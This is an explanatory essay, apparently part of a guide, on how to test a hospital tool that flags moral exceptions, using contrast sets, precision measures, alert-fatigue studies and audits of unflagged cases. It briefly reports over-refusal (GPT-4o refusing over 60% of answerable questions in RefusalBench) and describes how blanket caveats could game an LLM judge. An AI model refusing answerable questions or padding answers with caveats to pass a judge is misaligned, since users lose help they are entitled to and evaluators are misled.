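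*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) defines a *contrast set* as a group of very similar test items. Experts make small edits to an item, usually ones that change the right answer, and a model passes only if it gets the whole set right. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals.

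Each set should be scored as a whole because a system that never flags gets two of the three notes right but would fail the set. A system that flags each note at random half the time passes the whole set only one time in eight.

Gardner and colleagues found that one person could produce roughly 1,000 items in about a week for many datasets, though ethical cases that several people must judge would take longer. They advise against looking at a model's answers while writing items, because the items then tend to target that model's weaknesses.

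*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) contains 148 cases about breaking three rules, including the rule against jumping a queue. The cases differ in who benefits, who is harmed and whether the act defeats the rule's purpose. Of 86 people, 4 would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours go to the front, and 76 would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting. The cases were designed to test verdicts. To test flags instead, a developer could give the tool only the rule and leave the reason for breaking it in a note.

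The control pairs need as much care as the other pairs. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of phrases that differ by one to three tokens (words or parts of words). In some pairs, the change affects harm, honesty or consent. The control pairs use the same sentence patterns, but the change affects only manners, self-interest, workmanship or the quality of someone's reasoning. Tests of a flagging system need similar controls, such as a case that adds only that a son was rude to the nurse. He behaved badly, but his rudeness has no bearing on whether the refusal is his mother's own, so it should not trigger a flag.

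A supposedly irrelevant fact can also matter. When Shaw and colleagues chose their distracting passages, they left out events such as a death in the family, which might excuse a person from ordinary duties.

### What to count

Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are exceptions, and a system flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It withholds its advice whenever it flags a case.

| Measure | Invented result |
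|---|---|
| Share of exceptions flagged | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| False-flag rate | 95 of 950 ordinary cases (10%) |
| Share of all flags that fall on exceptions | 40 of 135 (30%) |
| Share of those 40 flags that name the right fact | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Accuracy on ordinary cases | 836 of 950 (88%) |

Overall accuracy is the wrong summary because a system that never flags anything scores higher than this one. It classifies 950 cases correctly as exceptions or ordinary cases, while this system classifies 895 correctly.

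A good result on one measure can hide a bad one on another. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered the source text behind a set of questions, sometimes so slightly that a competent model should still answer. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. It gave the right type of reason for refusing about 54% of the time.

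Separate measures can also show why a model lost accuracy. In Li and Gu's payphone experiment, for instance, false abstentions could account for nearly all of the accuracy the model lost on answerable questions.

The share of flags that fall on exceptions depends heavily on how common exceptions are. If b is the share of cases that are exceptions, s the share of exceptions flagged and f the false-flag rate, it equals

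b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

| Exceptions per 1,000 cases | Flags on exceptions | False flags | Share of flags on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The system is equally good in all three rows. Test sets often contain far more exceptions than a hospital sees, so a developer who quotes the share of correct flags from such a set will overstate how reliable the flags are in practice. With 50 exceptions per 1,000 cases, the false-flag rate would have to fall to about 4.2% for half the flags to be right.

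### What 135 flags do to their readers

If staff correct 32 of the 40 flagged exceptions but abandon sound advice on more than about a third of the 95 false flags, they do more harm than good. They may also stop reading the flags, a problem known in hospitals as *alert fatigue*.

Hospital software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of these overrides are reasonable, but some are not. The systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* cites a study of overridden drug-interaction alerts that counted 22 serious adverse drug events in three months.

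Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders about recommended care and almost none of the drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

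Clinicians' responses to six new reminders did not steadily decline, so the number of reminders and their repetition seem to matter more than familiarity. But clinicians who receive many reminders may differ from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Even so, it seems sensible not to repeat a flag for the same patient once someone has checked the flagged fact.

Rarer and more specific alerts may do better. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied software at a Taiwanese hospital that detects when no recorded diagnosis explains a drug and suggests the missing one. The software raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,558 prescriptions, and doctors acted on 57% of those alerts. The invented system above flags cases about six times as often.

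Acceptance fell from 72% to 51% over the year, though new departments joined in that period and may explain part of the fall. The study had no comparison group, and some of its authors worked for the company that makes the software. Also, a suggestion can be accepted without being right.

A system whose flags are correct 30% of the time would not be unusual. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies and found that the share of correct alerts ranged from 9% to 100%. None of the ten studies tested its system on outside data.

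### How a test can mislead

Developers often use a language model to judge whether each response contains a flag. The judge in AbstentionBench counted caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstention, so a model that ended every answer with "please use clinical judgement" could appear to catch every exception.

Ordinary mistakes by the judge also matter when exceptions are rare. Kirichenko and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If a judge mislabelled 12% of responses at random, the number of flags counted would rise from 135 to about 223, and only 16% of them would seem to fall on exceptions.

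Sorting responses into more precise categories can reveal differences that a single abstention rate would hide. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* separates responses that silently invent the missing fact, state an assumption, decline to answer, give a conditional answer or ask a question. Early in training, models learned to decline. They learned to ask questions and give conditional answers more gradually. To score flags, the developer can tell the judge which fact was omitted and ask whether the response names it. A person should still check a sample of the judge's decisions.

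The wording of test items can give the answer away, just as it can in training data. Gardner and colleagues cite a dataset of sentence pairs in which the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when one sentence follows from the other. A developer can check for these cues by training a simple word-counting program on some of the items and testing it on the rest. If it picks out the exceptions better than chance, the items need rewriting.

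Language models are also poor judges of the test items they write. In one of Muhamed and colleagues' two sets, models approved 91% of their own items on average and 82% of other models' items. The researchers kept an item only if every model approved it.

Testing only on famous cases can hide a model's errors. MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025) describes a study that altered well-known medical-ethics scenarios. The models sometimes missed the change and usually reverted to the familiar answer. A test that used only the original scenarios would have scored those answers as correct.

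People also disagree about which moral facts matter. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, twelve physicians each answered a sample of 1,248 difficult questions. The physicians agreed with one another 55.9% of the time, while three language models agreed with one another 76.8%. The models also wrote the questions, so their higher agreement doesn't show that they judge better.

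Reducing people's disagreement to one label loses information. In Jin and colleagues' data, 31.67% of people would let a small child break a pool rule against jumping in with a splash, and 4.65% would let a traveller jump the queue, but both cases are labelled "no". A developer should keep the percentages and separately score cases on which people disagree.

Neither test design covers a fact that nobody thought of. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can show that a model fails but can't confirm that it succeeds. A system that does well on test cases involving heart failure and interpreters might still miss a forged advance directive.

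### Checking the cases that raised no flag

Real cases can reveal exceptions the test writers missed, but a log of flags contains only the exceptions the system caught. In the invented example, the 10 exceptions the system missed are among the 865 unflagged cases.

A hospital can start by running the system silently to see what staff do without flags, though someone should be ready to step in if the system finds an urgent danger. *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* describes a study by Steele and colleagues in which prescribing rules ran in the background for 17 weeks before doctors saw any alerts. The researchers also reviewed a random sample of charts for adverse drug events before and after the alerts went live.

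After launch, reviewers should regularly read a random sample of unflagged cases, mixed with flagged ones, without knowing which are which. They need the whole record, not just the form. Graafsma and colleagues used a similar check in their review. Software ranked 5,625 articles by likely relevance, one reviewer stopped after screening a tenth, and two reviewers then read a random sample of the articles left out.

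A small sample of unflagged cases gives only a rough estimate of how many exceptions the system misses. A sample of 100 from the 865 unflagged cases would contain about one missed exception on average, with a 29% chance of containing none. If reviewers read 300 unflagged cases over several months and find no exceptions, the true rate of exceptions among unflagged cases could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, the system would miss about 9 exceptions for every 40 it caught, so it might be catching only 82% of them.

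Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by concentrating on suspicious cases. Suppose staff departed from the tool's advice in 65 of the 865 unflagged cases. Reviewers read all 65 and find 6 exceptions, then read a random 200 of the other 800 and find 1. Each case in the random sample stands for four, so the estimate is 6 + 4, or 10 missed exceptions. Reading only the 65 would have missed the cases in which staff and system overlooked the same fact. (The hospital could also run ExpertTest on the unflagged cases, to see whether doctors still know something that the system doesn't raise.)

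Chart review can't find a fact that nobody wrote down. For moral exceptions in particular, the hospital should choose a few unflagged cases at random and have someone question the patients in person while they are still there. For example, if staff talk privately with one in fifty patients who refuse treatment, whether or not the system raises a flag, they will sometimes hear about pressure that appears in no note. The developer can then turn each of these cases into a new matched pair for the next test.
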